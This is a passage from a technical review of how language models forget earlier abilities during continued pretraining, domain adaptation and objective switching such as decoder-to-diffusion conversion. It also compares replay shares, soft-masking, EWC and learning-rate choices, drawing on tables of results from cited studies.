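Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, continued training BERT-base with MLM on the same abstracts, also in five stages. Without any fine-tuning, they then tested its recall of facts from T-REx, a part of the LAMA test, and scored it in two ways.

In the fill-in method, the model sees a sentence such as "The native language of Marie Curie is ___", and its most probable word has to be the right one. It chooses from a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. In the multiple-choice method, a program puts each of a fixed set of answers into the gap and compares the complete statements. A statement's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the others:

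$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid s_{\setminus i})$$

Here $s_{\setminus i}$ is the statement with token $i$ hidden. The model is right if the true statement has the highest score. Before the new training, BERT got 31.3% of the facts right with the fill-in method and 40.5% with multiple choice. The table shows how much of each score remained:

| After stage | Fill-in | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
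| 1 | 24% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 39% |
| 4 | 4% | 39% |

The Marie Curie sentence shows why the two methods differ so much. After all five stages, BERT's top three words for the gap were "considered", "discussed" and "presented", which are sensible words after "is" in a physics abstract. Suppose BERT originally gave "Polish" a probability of 30% and "French" 10%, and the new training cut these to 0.3% and 0.1% while raising "considered" to 20%. The fill-in answer would be wrong, but "Polish" would still be three times as likely as "French", so the model could still pick it from a list of languages.

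Ploner and colleagues conclude that the fill-in method is an unreliable measure of how much factual knowledge remains. That seems right, but the multiple-choice results also show a large loss. They note that guessing alone would earn roughly 10% of the original multiple-choice score. Of the part above chance, only about 32% remained after four stages. So BERT had become much worse at telling true statements from false ones, in addition to switching to a different style of sentence.

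The fall was smaller on BEAR, the team's own set of 7,731 facts, which balances the possible answers so that a model can't score well by favouring common ones. BERT started at only 18.4% on BEAR.

### How both findings can hold

The two studies used the same text and objective, and nearly the same model. Putting their BERT results together shows a pattern. The last column corrects for guessing, which gives 50% on QNLI and about 4% on the multiple-choice facts:

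| Test | Team | Before | After | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, full fine-tuning | Cossu and colleagues | 90.4 | 90.0 | 1% |
| QNLI, one pass | Cossu and colleagues | 90.4 | 89.3 | 3% |
| QNLI, classifier only | Cossu and colleagues | 77.9 | 73.4 | 16% |
| Facts, multiple choice | Ploner and colleagues | 40.5 | 15.6 | 68% |
| Facts, fill-in | Ploner and colleagues | 31.3 | 1.4 | 96% |

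Forgetting appears greater in tests that allow less relearning. Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that a probe no longer detects. It replaces the old output layer, along with any bias that layer had towards words like "considered", and QNLI's roughly 100,000 labelled examples can then readjust the other layers.

But the tests also measure different things. QNLI gives the model the sentence that may contain the answer, so it can do the task without remembering any particular fact. BERT could have permanently forgotten Marie Curie's native language and still scored 90%. Earlier results support both explanations. In the artificial-grammar experiments, models stopped producing rules that their internal representations still contained, but in *BERTnesia*, large losses of factual knowledge remained even after the team trained new output layers.

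Neither team ran both kinds of test on the same model. One could distinguish between the explanations by briefly fine-tuning the BERT model further pretrained on the abstracts to complete half of the T-REx facts, then testing it on the other half. If it could again complete most of the facts in that second half, it had kept them and lost only the ability to produce them.

The answer matters less to the dispute about the retained MLM loss than it might seem, because BERT failed the direct probes even though MLM was the only objective in this training. Training a model to predict masked words in new text doesn't protect facts that the text never mentions.

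### Two measures on one model

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Pretraining*, did measure masked-word prediction and fine-tuned performance on the same models. They trained RoBERTa-base on full papers from four fields in turn: biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics. Then they went back to biomedicine to see what was left. ChemProt asks how a chemical and a protein interact, and RCT asks what role a sentence plays in a medical abstract. Both scores are F1 after fine-tuning, while a lower masked-word loss is better:

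| Continued pretraining | Masked-word loss, biomedicine | ChemProt | RCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 82.0 | 78.1 |
| Biomedicine only | 1.21 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Four fields in turn | 1.65 | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| Same, replaying from 100,000 stored examples | 1.74 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Same, replaying from 10 million | 1.44 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Same, with output matching | 1.39 | 83.4 | 81.2 |

Training on the three later fields erased 57% of what RoBERTa had gained in predicting biomedical words, half of its gain on RCT and nearly all of its gain on ChemProt. Fine-tuning did not recover these losses here. The gains were small, though, and the ChemProt scores varied by about half a point between runs. Even after four fields, RoBERTa was no worse at biomedicine than when it started, so it forgot what it had learned in the earlier stages of continued pretraining, not in the original pretraining.

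In the replay row with the larger store of old examples, the masked-word loss fell by 0.3, while the fine-tuned scores barely moved. A developer who looked only at the loss would therefore overestimate how much the larger store helped on the tasks. With the smaller store, the loss was even higher than with no replay, which Jin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the stored examples.

Output matching worked best on the early fields. The team trained the model to match its previous checkpoint's outputs on both the new papers and the stored ones, and kept the MLM loss. This took about 70% more time than plain training, and scores on the two physics tasks fell by about 3 points. The team suggests that output matching made the model too rigid to learn the last field well.

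They also trained RoBERTa on tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020, but evaluated it mainly on recent data, since few people need a model that is good at old tweets. Some forgetting may therefore be harmless in an application like this. RoBERTa's score for predicting hashtags in 2020 rose from 56.4 to 59.9, and from 39.3 to 44.0 when the labelled examples came from 2014 and the test from 2020.

### Shrinking the updates to important units

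Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, tried to protect old knowledge inside the network, without storing old text. Their method, soft-masking, gives every attention head and neuron an importance $I$ between 0 and 1 and shrinks the gradient $g$ of its weights accordingly:

$$\hat{g} = (1 - I)\,g$$

An importance of 0.9 lets through only a tenth of the gradient. Soft-masking acts only on the updates, so it doesn't change how the model computes its predictions, and it is unrelated to masking words.

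The team measures a unit's importance by multiplying its output by a dummy factor of 1 and computing how strongly a loss responds to changes in that factor. For a domain the model has just learned, the loss is the MLM loss on that domain's text. For the original pretraining, they assume the data is unavailable, so they run the same text through the model twice with different random dropout and use the KL divergence between the two outputs as the loss. A unit that strongly affects this divergence matters for the model's stability, which they treat as a sign that it holds general knowledge. After each domain, every unit keeps the highest importance it has had so far.

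They trained RoBERTa on six domains in turn, including restaurant reviews and papers on artificial intelligence, then fine-tuned it on one task from each. Forgetting is the average fall in a domain's score between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence, leaving out the last domain. A negative value means that later domains helped:

| Method | Final F1 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
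| Original RoBERTa | 73.6 | – |
| Separate model for each domain | 76.4 | – |
| One model, no protection | 76.4 | 1.1 |
| One model, EWC | 74.8 | 0.0 |
| One model, soft-masking only | 76.5 | −0.5 |
| One model, soft-masking and a contrastive loss | 77.9 | −1.1 |

EWC prevented almost all forgetting, but the model also learned less, so its final score was lower than with no protection. A low forgetting rate is therefore not enough to recommend a method. Soft-masking did not limit learning in this way, but by itself it hardly improved the final score. Most of the improvement appeared only when the team added a contrastive loss, which pushes the model to learn something different from what the important units already encode. With the contrastive loss but no soft-masking, the final score was 77.2.

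When Ke and colleagues removed the protection for general knowledge, the final score fell from 77.9 to 77.0. This suggests the dropout substitute picks out something useful. But all six tasks belong to the new domains, so the scores can't show whether RoBERTa kept its skills on other kinds of text.

### Billions of words of medicine

The physics abstracts were a small corpus. Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, trained RoBERTa-base on over 4 billion tokens of biomedical articles, again with ordinary MLM, and found that even fine-tuned scores fell. Their general average covers five GLUE tasks, SQuAD and a test of recognising names in news articles:

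| Continued pretraining | General tasks | Biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Biomedical text | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| General and biomedical text mixed | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| Biomedical text, a little replay | 86.0 | 77.2 |
| Biomedical text, lower layers learn more slowly | 87.7 | 74.4 |
| Biomedical text, EWC | 87.9 | 77.3 |

The fall of 3.9 points probably overstates the typical damage. The team chose those five GLUE tasks because they had suffered most in an earlier comparison between BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical papers. In that comparison, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 57.8 to 37.8, but the score for recognising paraphrases rose.

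EWC came out best, which is surprising given how badly it did with the invented biographies. The difference may be partly in the testing, since the biography experiments tested recall of facts directly, while Arumae and colleagues fine-tuned their models first. Nearly all of EWC's lead over plain training on the biomedical tasks comes from one of the three tests, a set of yes-or-no questions, so the lead is less solid than it looks. EWC also requires some old data, since the team needed a sample of general text to estimate which weights were important.

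Slowing down the lower layers needs no old text at all. Each layer learns at a fixed fraction of the rate of the layer above it:

$$\eta_{l-1} = \eta_l / \rho$$

At the strongest setting, $\rho = 2.6$, the lowest of the model's 14 layers learns about 250,000 times more slowly than the top one, which comes close to freezing the lower layers. The general average stayed at 88.3, but the model had more trouble learning later domains. This result supports the suspicion that freezing explains much of APOLLO's steady GLUE average.

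The comparison is unfair to replay because the team stored only 0.1% of the general text and mixed it in according to its size, so it made up roughly half a percent of the training data. In the mixed run, the general average still fell by 2.1 points, even though more than four fifths of the text was general and came from the same kinds of sources as RoBERTa's own pretraining. A good part of the damage may therefore have come from restarting training, as in the SpanBERT experiments, rather than from the medical text.

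Arumae and colleagues then continued pretraining on 659 million tokens of clinical notes. Without protection, the general average dropped further, to 83.0. It was 84.5 with replay, 87.0 with EWC and 87.5 with slower learning in the lower layers. The unprotected model scored highest on the clinical tasks, at 84.8, compared with 83.3 to 84.2 for the others.

### Newer corpora and newer encoders

Losses this large also occur outside medicine. In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) trained RoBERTa-base on web pages about manufacturing, and its GLUE average fell from 86.4 to 81.8. Its score fell by about 14 points on judging grammar and by about 10 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples. On QQP, which has over 360,000, the score fell by only 0.5. This fits the idea that fine-tuning repairs damage when it has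 enough data. However, Armingaud and Besançon took RoBERTa's original scores from its 2019 paper, so differences in fine-tuning may account for some of the fall.

Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, reports that ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, was trained on roughly 500 times as much text as BERT. Stammbach nonetheless finds that further MLM training on US court opinions improves ModernBERT's performance on legal tasks.

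Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, measured what such training costs. They continued several encoders on bug reports, programmers' questions and similar text, with each model's original masking rate and no protection against forgetting. They then fine-tuned them on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE:

| Model | Before | After 3.3 billion tokens | At another point in the same run |
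|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 59.3 | 55.1 | 57.7 (11.7 billion) |
| RoBERTa-base | 64.8 | 60.2 | 63.6 (11.7 billion) |
| ModernBERT-base | 57.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 (9.0 billion) |
| ModernBERT-large | 67.9 | 62.3 | 69.0 (2.9 billion) |

BERT-large didn't change, and RoBERTa-large lost 2.0 points. Decoders in the same study mostly held steady or improved.

ModernBERT-large dropped sharply, by 6.7 points, between 2.9 and 3.3 billion tokens. Peña and Herbold suggest that forgetting can set in quickly, but they used a single random seed throughout and can't rule out chance. Chance seems more likely because the learning rate was close to its minimum by then, so the weights can't have moved far.

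The learning rate may also explain why BERT-base and RoBERTa-base seemed to recover as they were trained on more of the new text. At 3.3 billion tokens, their learning rate was still above 80% of its maximum, and by the end of training it had dropped to 10%. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can look worse than the finished model, so some of the apparent forgetting may be temporary.

*Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) avoids part of this problem by continuing from a public ModernBERT checkpoint saved before the final stage of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to nearly zero. Starting from the finished model would mean raising the rate again. The rate instead decays at the end of the adaptation, on climate text. Running the same adaptation from both checkpoints and comparing the resulting models on general tasks would show how much of the usual drop in scores comes from raising the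 rate and how much from the new text.

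## Switching between next-word and masked-word prediction

Continuing BERT's pretraining on physics abstracts changed the text but kept the objective. Other teams have changed the objective instead, switching a model from next-token prediction to masked-word prediction, or vice versa, while training on general text. If similarity of format prevents forgetting, as APOLLO's argument implies, such a switch should cause marked forgetting unless training still includes the old loss.

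The switch changes the decoder's attention mask as well as which tokens it predicts. A decoder has a causal attention mask, which lets each position use only the tokens up to that point. Masked-word prediction removes this mask, so the model can use words to the right of a gap, although it never learned to. Removing the mask doesn't alter the weights, so one can restore it after the new training and measure the next-token loss again. This would test the old ability directly and take little compute, but most teams report only how well the model works in its new form.

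### Two early switches

T5's pretraining removes 15% of the tokens, mostly in short stretches, and trains the model to write out what is missing. T5 therefore never saw text without gap markers, and every output it learned to write began with one. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), which aimed to steer a frozen T5 with learned prompts, tried to undo this under the heading "Unlearning Span Corruption". It trained T5 for up to 100,000 more steps to continue a text from its beginning, without the old objective. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) reports that a later T5 adapted this way had a million steps of gap-filling, then 100,000 steps of the new training at half the batch size, or 5% as many examples. Forgetting was the aim here, so the case provides little evidence about how to avoid it.

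By contrast, UL2R, the method in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), kept something close to the old objective while teaching PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter decoder, to fill gaps in text. In half of the training, PaLM still predicted the rest of a text from its start. A quarter used ordinary gaps and a quarter used very long ones. The team chose this mixture because it worked well and was simpler than an earlier one with seven tasks, so the half share is not an estimate of how much of the old objective PaLM needed.

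### From decoder to encoder

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled test of switching to MLM in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They pretrained two 610-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, one with next-token prediction and one with MLM at a 40% masking rate. They then continued training both with MLM on text from the same collection, for 2,000, 12,000 or 22,000 steps. The longest run used about 52 billion tokens.

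The team fine-tuned every model on twelve datasets, three for each of four kinds of task: classifying sentences, recognising names, answering questions about a passage, and search. The table shows the averages:

| Pretraining | Further MLM steps | Classification | Names | Questions | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 0 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| MLM | 22,000 | 87.5 | 92.1 | 67.7 | 80.5 |
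| Next-token | 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| Next-token | 2,000 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Next-token | 12,000 | 87.8 | 92.8 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| Next-token | 22,000 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 66.6 | 80.7 |

None of the four average scores fell after the switch, and the converted decoder scored higher than the model trained on MLM throughout on everything except question answering. Most of the large gain on question answering came from one dataset, ReCoRD, where the score rose from 0.4 to 52.1. Fine-tuning let all the models attend in both directions, which the decoder had never done before, so its scores before the switch were low for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

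The decoder started with an advantage on just one task, name recognition. It kept that advantage, but the lead was only half a point, and an MLM model pretrained with 20% masking did just as well.

Better evidence that earlier learning survived comes from a model that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained from scratch with 22,000 steps of MLM. It scored 86.1 on classification, 51.4 on questions and 77.5 on search, well below the decoder that received the same amount of MLM after next-token pretraining. So some of what the decoder had learned earlier was still useful under the new objective, even though the team did not keep a next-token loss.

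That finding is about transfer, however. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't report whether the converted model could still predict the next token. Developers who want an encoder don't need to know this, but researchers would need to know it to claim that the switch causes no forgetting. The team has released its checkpoints, so anyone could restore the causal mask and test next-token prediction.

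### From decoder to diffusion model

A masked-diffusion language model generates text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several rounds, often many tokens at a time. Developers are interested in such models mainly because they could be faster than decoders, which write one token per step. To train one, a program picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability, and computes

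$$L_{\text{diff}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M_t}\log P(w_i \mid \tilde{x}_t)\right]$$

where $M_t$ is the set of hidden positions, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the text with its gaps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, masking rates and choices of hidden tokens. In a passage of 200 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 20 tokens and gives each a weight of 10, while a rate of 0.5 hides about 100 with a weight of 2. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe this kind of objective as a mixture of classical MLM losses. An encoder like BERT is therefore already close to it, and *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) asks whether such encoders can generate text directly. Starting from a decoder is a bigger change.

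Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, converted GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters into diffusion models. They gradually removed the causal mask but kept the shift, which means the model predicts each word from the position before it. In "the bus took a longer route", the converted models predict a hidden "longer" from the position of "a", as a decoder would, whereas a BERT-style model predicts it from its own position. Their recipe optimizes the standard masked-diffusion loss directly, as *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) confirms, and adds no next-token loss.

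The largest of these models, DiffuLLaMA, scored 18.5 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 45.4 for the Llama model it came from. Gong and colleagues suggest that the training, at most 65 billion tokens, may have been too short to preserve general knowledge. More training on a new objective would usually make ordinary forgetting worse, so their explanation makes more sense if part of the drop is a failure to use old knowledge under the new objective, or if the model can relearn the lost facts from general text.

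A longer conversion did much better. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a diffusion model on 580 billion tokens of public text, mathematics and code, again with the shift but without a next-token loss. Qwen's own pretraining had used 18 trillion tokens. The team tested both models under the same protocol, without fine-tuning them:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream 7B |
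|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.0 | 73.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 63.6 | 56.2 |
| Sudoku | 21.0 | 81.0 |

Across the 13 tests of general ability, mathematics and code, eight scores fell and five rose, and the average dropped by 0.8 points. If the three planning tests, including Sudoku, are added, the average rises by 4.6 points. The planning gains mostly reflect the new objective, because a model that can work in any order is well suited to filling in a grid. An overall average would hide the fall in common sense and programming.

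The drop of 0.8 is a net figure, since training on 580 billion tokens also teaches a model a good deal. Ye and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate quickly destroys the left-to-right knowledge in the starting weights. They also found that a smaller model initialised from Llama kept a lower diffusion loss than one trained from scratch, throughout 200 billion tokens of training. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a similar head start for a pretrained model, which brought its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, below 50 in 8,000 steps, compared with about 350,000 from scratch. Both results show that pretrained models learn the new objective faster, but a model could do so while losing much of its old ability.

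### Changing the objective in stages

Developers disagree about how different the two objectives are. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) calls masked diffusion and next-token models "strikingly similar" in input–output format. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn that switching directly often causes "severe degradation of pretrained knowledge". Both can be right, because two objectives may have the same inputs and outputs but require the model to use different context. Similarity in format is therefore hard to use as a rule for when to drop the old loss.

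Bie and colleagues therefore change the objective in stages. They use block diffusion, in which the model writes blocks from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block in any order. With a block size of 1, this is next-token prediction. They increase the size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, which makes a whole training sequence one block, and train on a large corpus at that size. Then they shrink the blocks again, for example to 32. This last step adds no separate next-token loss, but it restores some of the left-to-right order. *Efficient-DLM* also uses small blocks to preserve what the model learned from left-to-right training.

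The team converted two decoders from the Ling series, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, into diffusion models. After instruction training, the smaller diffusion model averaged 64.3 on 47 tests, compared with 65.8 for its Ling counterpart. The larger one averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2. Despite these similar averages, the diffusion models scored lower on TriviaQA, by 4.3 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by 8.8 and 5.1. The diffusion models and the Ling models also had different instruction training, so the conversion may not be the only cause of these differences.

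The developers of RND1 converted the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 decoder using 500 billion tokens, and removed the causal mask all at once rather than gradually. According to Bie and colleagues, they found that they had to restrict updates to some of the layers to prevent catastrophic forgetting of knowledge.

### The original text with a new objective

Most of these conversions train on text that differs from the original pretraining data, so some of the damage could come from the change in text. *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge* (Lu, Zhu and Clark, 2026) largely avoids this problem by converting OLMoE, a small decoder, on its own pretraining mixture, which is public. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts.

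They tried several recipes, each with about a billion tokens or slightly fewer. One trained all the weights. Another froze the experts and penalised changes in the model's internal representations, an approach that *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) proposes for such conversions. A third used block diffusion. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, and the HumanEval figure counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works:

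| Test | OLMoE | All weights | Frozen experts, alignment | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 19.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Short answers from a passage | 67.4 | – | 44.0 | 22.0 |
| Valid JSON | 99.6 | – | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 23.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MBPP | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models kept about 77% of OLMoE's MMLU-Pro score but almost none of its ability to write programs or JSON, a structured data format. The 77% overstates how much they kept, because guessing earns roughly 10% on MMLU-Pro. The models lost nearly half of OLMoE's margin over guessing.

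Longer outputs suffered most, possibly in part because errors accumulate. If a model got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all the tokens in a 100-token program right only 37% of the time. Filling in several tokens at once adds another source of error, because the model can't base its choice of one token on its choices for the others.

This is the strongest evidence for the format argument. The training text was still the original mixture, but switching the objective without keeping the old loss ruined the model's ability to produce valid JSON. Lu and colleagues did not run a control with a billion more tokens of next-token prediction, but restarting training could hardly explain a fall in valid JSON from 99.6% to almost nothing. They also did not add a next-token loss to the conversion, so it is unknown whether that would have helped.

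### Keeping a frozen copy of the old model

Lu and colleagues then compared two ways of converting the same Qwen3 decoder that RND1 started from. Both trained the same set of weights, about 3% of the total, on a billion tokens. In the first, a single network both read the text so far and filled in the masked block. In the second, a frozen copy of the original decoder read the text, and a trainable copy filled in the block using the frozen copy's internal states.

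| Test | Qwen3 | One network | With frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 55.4 | 45.4 | 54.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.2 | 8.0 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 89.2 | 6.2 | 71.6 |
| MBPP | 74.6 | 0.4 | 53.4 |

The single network's HumanEval score barely changed between 250 million and a billion tokens. The two methods also differed in their losses and masking schedules, so freezing may not explain the whole gap. To isolate the effect of freezing, Lu and colleagues repeated the second method with the reading copy trainable. After about 500 million tokens, HumanEval was nearly the same with and without freezing (64.0 and 63.8), but MMLU-Pro was 54.2 with freezing and 40.8 without. Freezing seems to have protected knowledge, while splitting the work between two networks may have preserved programming ability. But the run without freezing trained twice as many weights at a learning rate chosen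 for the smaller set, which could explain some of the lost knowledge.

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) goes further and preserves the original decoder by freezing all its weights. It trains only small add-on matrices, which draft several tokens at once. The original decoder then accepts or rejects each draft, so its probabilities still determine the output.

### New scores and old abilities

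How much a converted model appears to have forgotten can depend heavily on how it generates text. In Lu and colleagues' tests, RND1 solved 90.6% of HumanEval problems within ten randomly sampled attempts, slightly more than the Qwen3 decoder it was converted from. When both models always chose their most probable output, RND1 solved 14.6% and Qwen3 about 53%. The same weights could therefore be reported as keeping all of Qwen3's performance on HumanEval or losing nearly three quarters of it.

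RND1 seems to have preserved its knowledge less well than its programming ability. With Lu and colleagues' decoder, it scored 43.4 on MMLU-Pro, no better than the single network they had trained on a five-hundredth as many tokens. The two models were trained differently, and RND1's scores vary with the decoder, but long training evidently doesn't restore every ability equally.

Something of the old model does survive in the weights. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) takes the change in weights that instruction training or similar later training made to a decoder, and adds it to a diffusion model converted from the same decoder:

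$$w = w_{\text{diffusion}} + (w_{\text{post-trained}} - w_{\text{base}})$$

The added skills can work without further training, even though the change was computed for a model that generates text from left to right. This would be unlikely if conversion had completely rearranged the network.

*DreamingGoose* (2026) reports that its converted models kept some of their factual knowledge but scored zero at looking up items given earlier in the same sequence, a task on which the original models had scored between 0.34 and 0.58. The conversion also replaced attention with a recurrent architecture, so the new objective may not have caused the loss.

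Only one check comes close to testing the old ability directly. Lu and colleagues set up their diffusion system to write one token at a time from left to right, as a decoder does. Under these rules, the system nearly matched the original decoder's score with the original weights, but not with the trained weights. The trained model could no longer write well from left to right, and testing it only as a diffusion system would not have revealed this loss.

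## How much old data next-token models need

Most developers who continue training a large decoder keep its next-token prediction objective and change only the text. Because the loss stays the same, they need to decide how much of the original pretraining text, if any, to mix with the new.

### Setting the replay share

If a developer wants to train on $N$ new tokens with a replay share of $\rho$, the run needs $N/(1-\rho)$ tokens in total. For 10 billion new tokens, that gives:

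| Replay share | Old tokens | Total tokens | Weight of the old loss, $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 billion | 10.1 billion | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 billion | 11.1 billion | 0.11 |
| 25% | 3.3 billion | 13.3 billion | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10 billion | 20 billion | 1 |

The last column is $\rho/(1-\rho)$, the average weight of the old loss relative to the new loss. Some teams fix the total number of training tokens instead of adding old data to a fixed amount of new data. With a total of 10 billion tokens, a 25% share of old data leaves 7.5 billion for new data. The same share can therefore mean extra compute in one experiment and less new text in another.

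None of these shares reflects how much text the model originally learned from. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider Nemotron-12B, an Nvidia model pretrained on about 20 trillion tokens. If training on 5 billion new tokens weighted the old and new text by their true quantities, the old loss would count about 4,000 times as much as the new one. Any practical share therefore allows some forgetting so that the model can learn the new text.

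### Raising the learning rate again

Pretraining usually ends with the learning rate close to zero. If training continued at that rate, the model would keep what it knows but learn the new text very slowly. Developers therefore raise the learning rate again when the new training starts, which is called re-warming. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the model, lowered the rate again over the course of the new text, and replayed some of the old text. They report that this recipe can match training from scratch on the old and new text together.

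Re-warming the learning rate tends to increase forgetting because it lets the weights move further. The SpanBERT experiments suggest that it can do some damage even on familiar text. However, Peña and Herbold's runs suggest that part of the damage fades as the rate falls again.

One way to avoid re-warming is to start from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, as *Climate-ModernBERT* did. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) tested a similar approach on 150-million-parameter decoders trained on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. It compared the usual method, which gives each stage its own learning-rate schedule, with a single schedule that kept the rate high until the last tenth of training. The usual method would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much new data to match the single schedule.

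Kotha and Liang think the gain probably comes from not re-warming the model and not resetting the optimizer, but the shape of the schedule changed too. They measured how well the models learned the new data and did not measure forgetting. Most developers can't use this method because they have only the finished model. Kotha and Liang ask model developers to release the earlier checkpoints as well.

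### When 1% is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of very small replay shares. They pretrained five decoders with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 other kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each. The replay shares ranged from zero to 5%. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

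$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+B\rho)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens and $N$ is the number of model parameters. The team fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks as the model gets larger.

Replay appears in the formula only as a multiplier on the size of the model. For scientific papers from arXiv, $B$ is 544, so a 1% share makes the multiplier 6.4. In other words, a model with 1% replay should forget as little as one 6.4 times its size without replay. With the published constants, the formula gives roughly these increases in pretraining loss for a model with 334 million parameters and 9 million new tokens:

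| New text | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| arXiv papers | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Legal texts | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Text that differs most from the pretraining data causes the most forgetting, and replay helps most there but makes hardly any difference with Wikipedia. About 0.05 or 0.06 of every figure is the constant $E$, which replay doesn't reduce. Since $E$ is almost the same for all kinds of text, it may come from restarting training.

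A 1% share of old data can contain more text than the entire new dataset, because the model goes through the new text many times while the replay keeps supplying fresh text. A full run of 12,000 steps on the 109-million-parameter model covers about 390 million tokens, so 1% is nearly 4 million tokens of old text. That is more than all the new text in the runs that had 3 million tokens or fewer. The amounts of old text behind the reported results were smaller, because Bethune and colleagues evaluated each model at the step where it did best on held-out new text, which could come well before the end.

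That choice also limits how far the 1% rule applies. The loss on pretraining text was still rising when they measured it, and the formula has no term for the length of training. They also kept the learning rate at a thirtieth of its pretraining peak. So the result covers short fine-tuning on a small corpus at a low learning rate. A little replay may be enough there because it only has to steer the model towards one of many good solutions, as in the earlier example with a spare weight.

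### Billions of new tokens

Longer training seems to need more replay. Thede and colleagues continued training Nemotron-12B on legal text for 12.4 billion tokens, with a higher learning rate and replay from the model's real pretraining corpus. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, and as the average fall in accuracy across four groups of tests covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages:

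| Replay share | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on old text | Fall on tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.492 | – | – |
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |

The first 10% of replay removed 77% of the rise in loss, and the next 10% removed only another 8%. Up to a replay share of 20%, the model learned the legal text as well as it did without replay, even though all the runs had the same total number of tokens. The legal corpus had only about 5 billion tokens and the model went through it more than twice, so replay mostly took the place of repeated text.

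Replay does less for test accuracy. Using 10% old data prevents only 45% of the fall in accuracy, and with 50% accuracy still falls by 3.6 points. The loss therefore overstates the benefit of replay, as it did in the biomedical runs by Jin and colleagues. The measured fall in accuracy may be slightly too large, because the team counted a gain in any group of tests as zero, so random gains could not cancel random drops. They also ran each condition only once.

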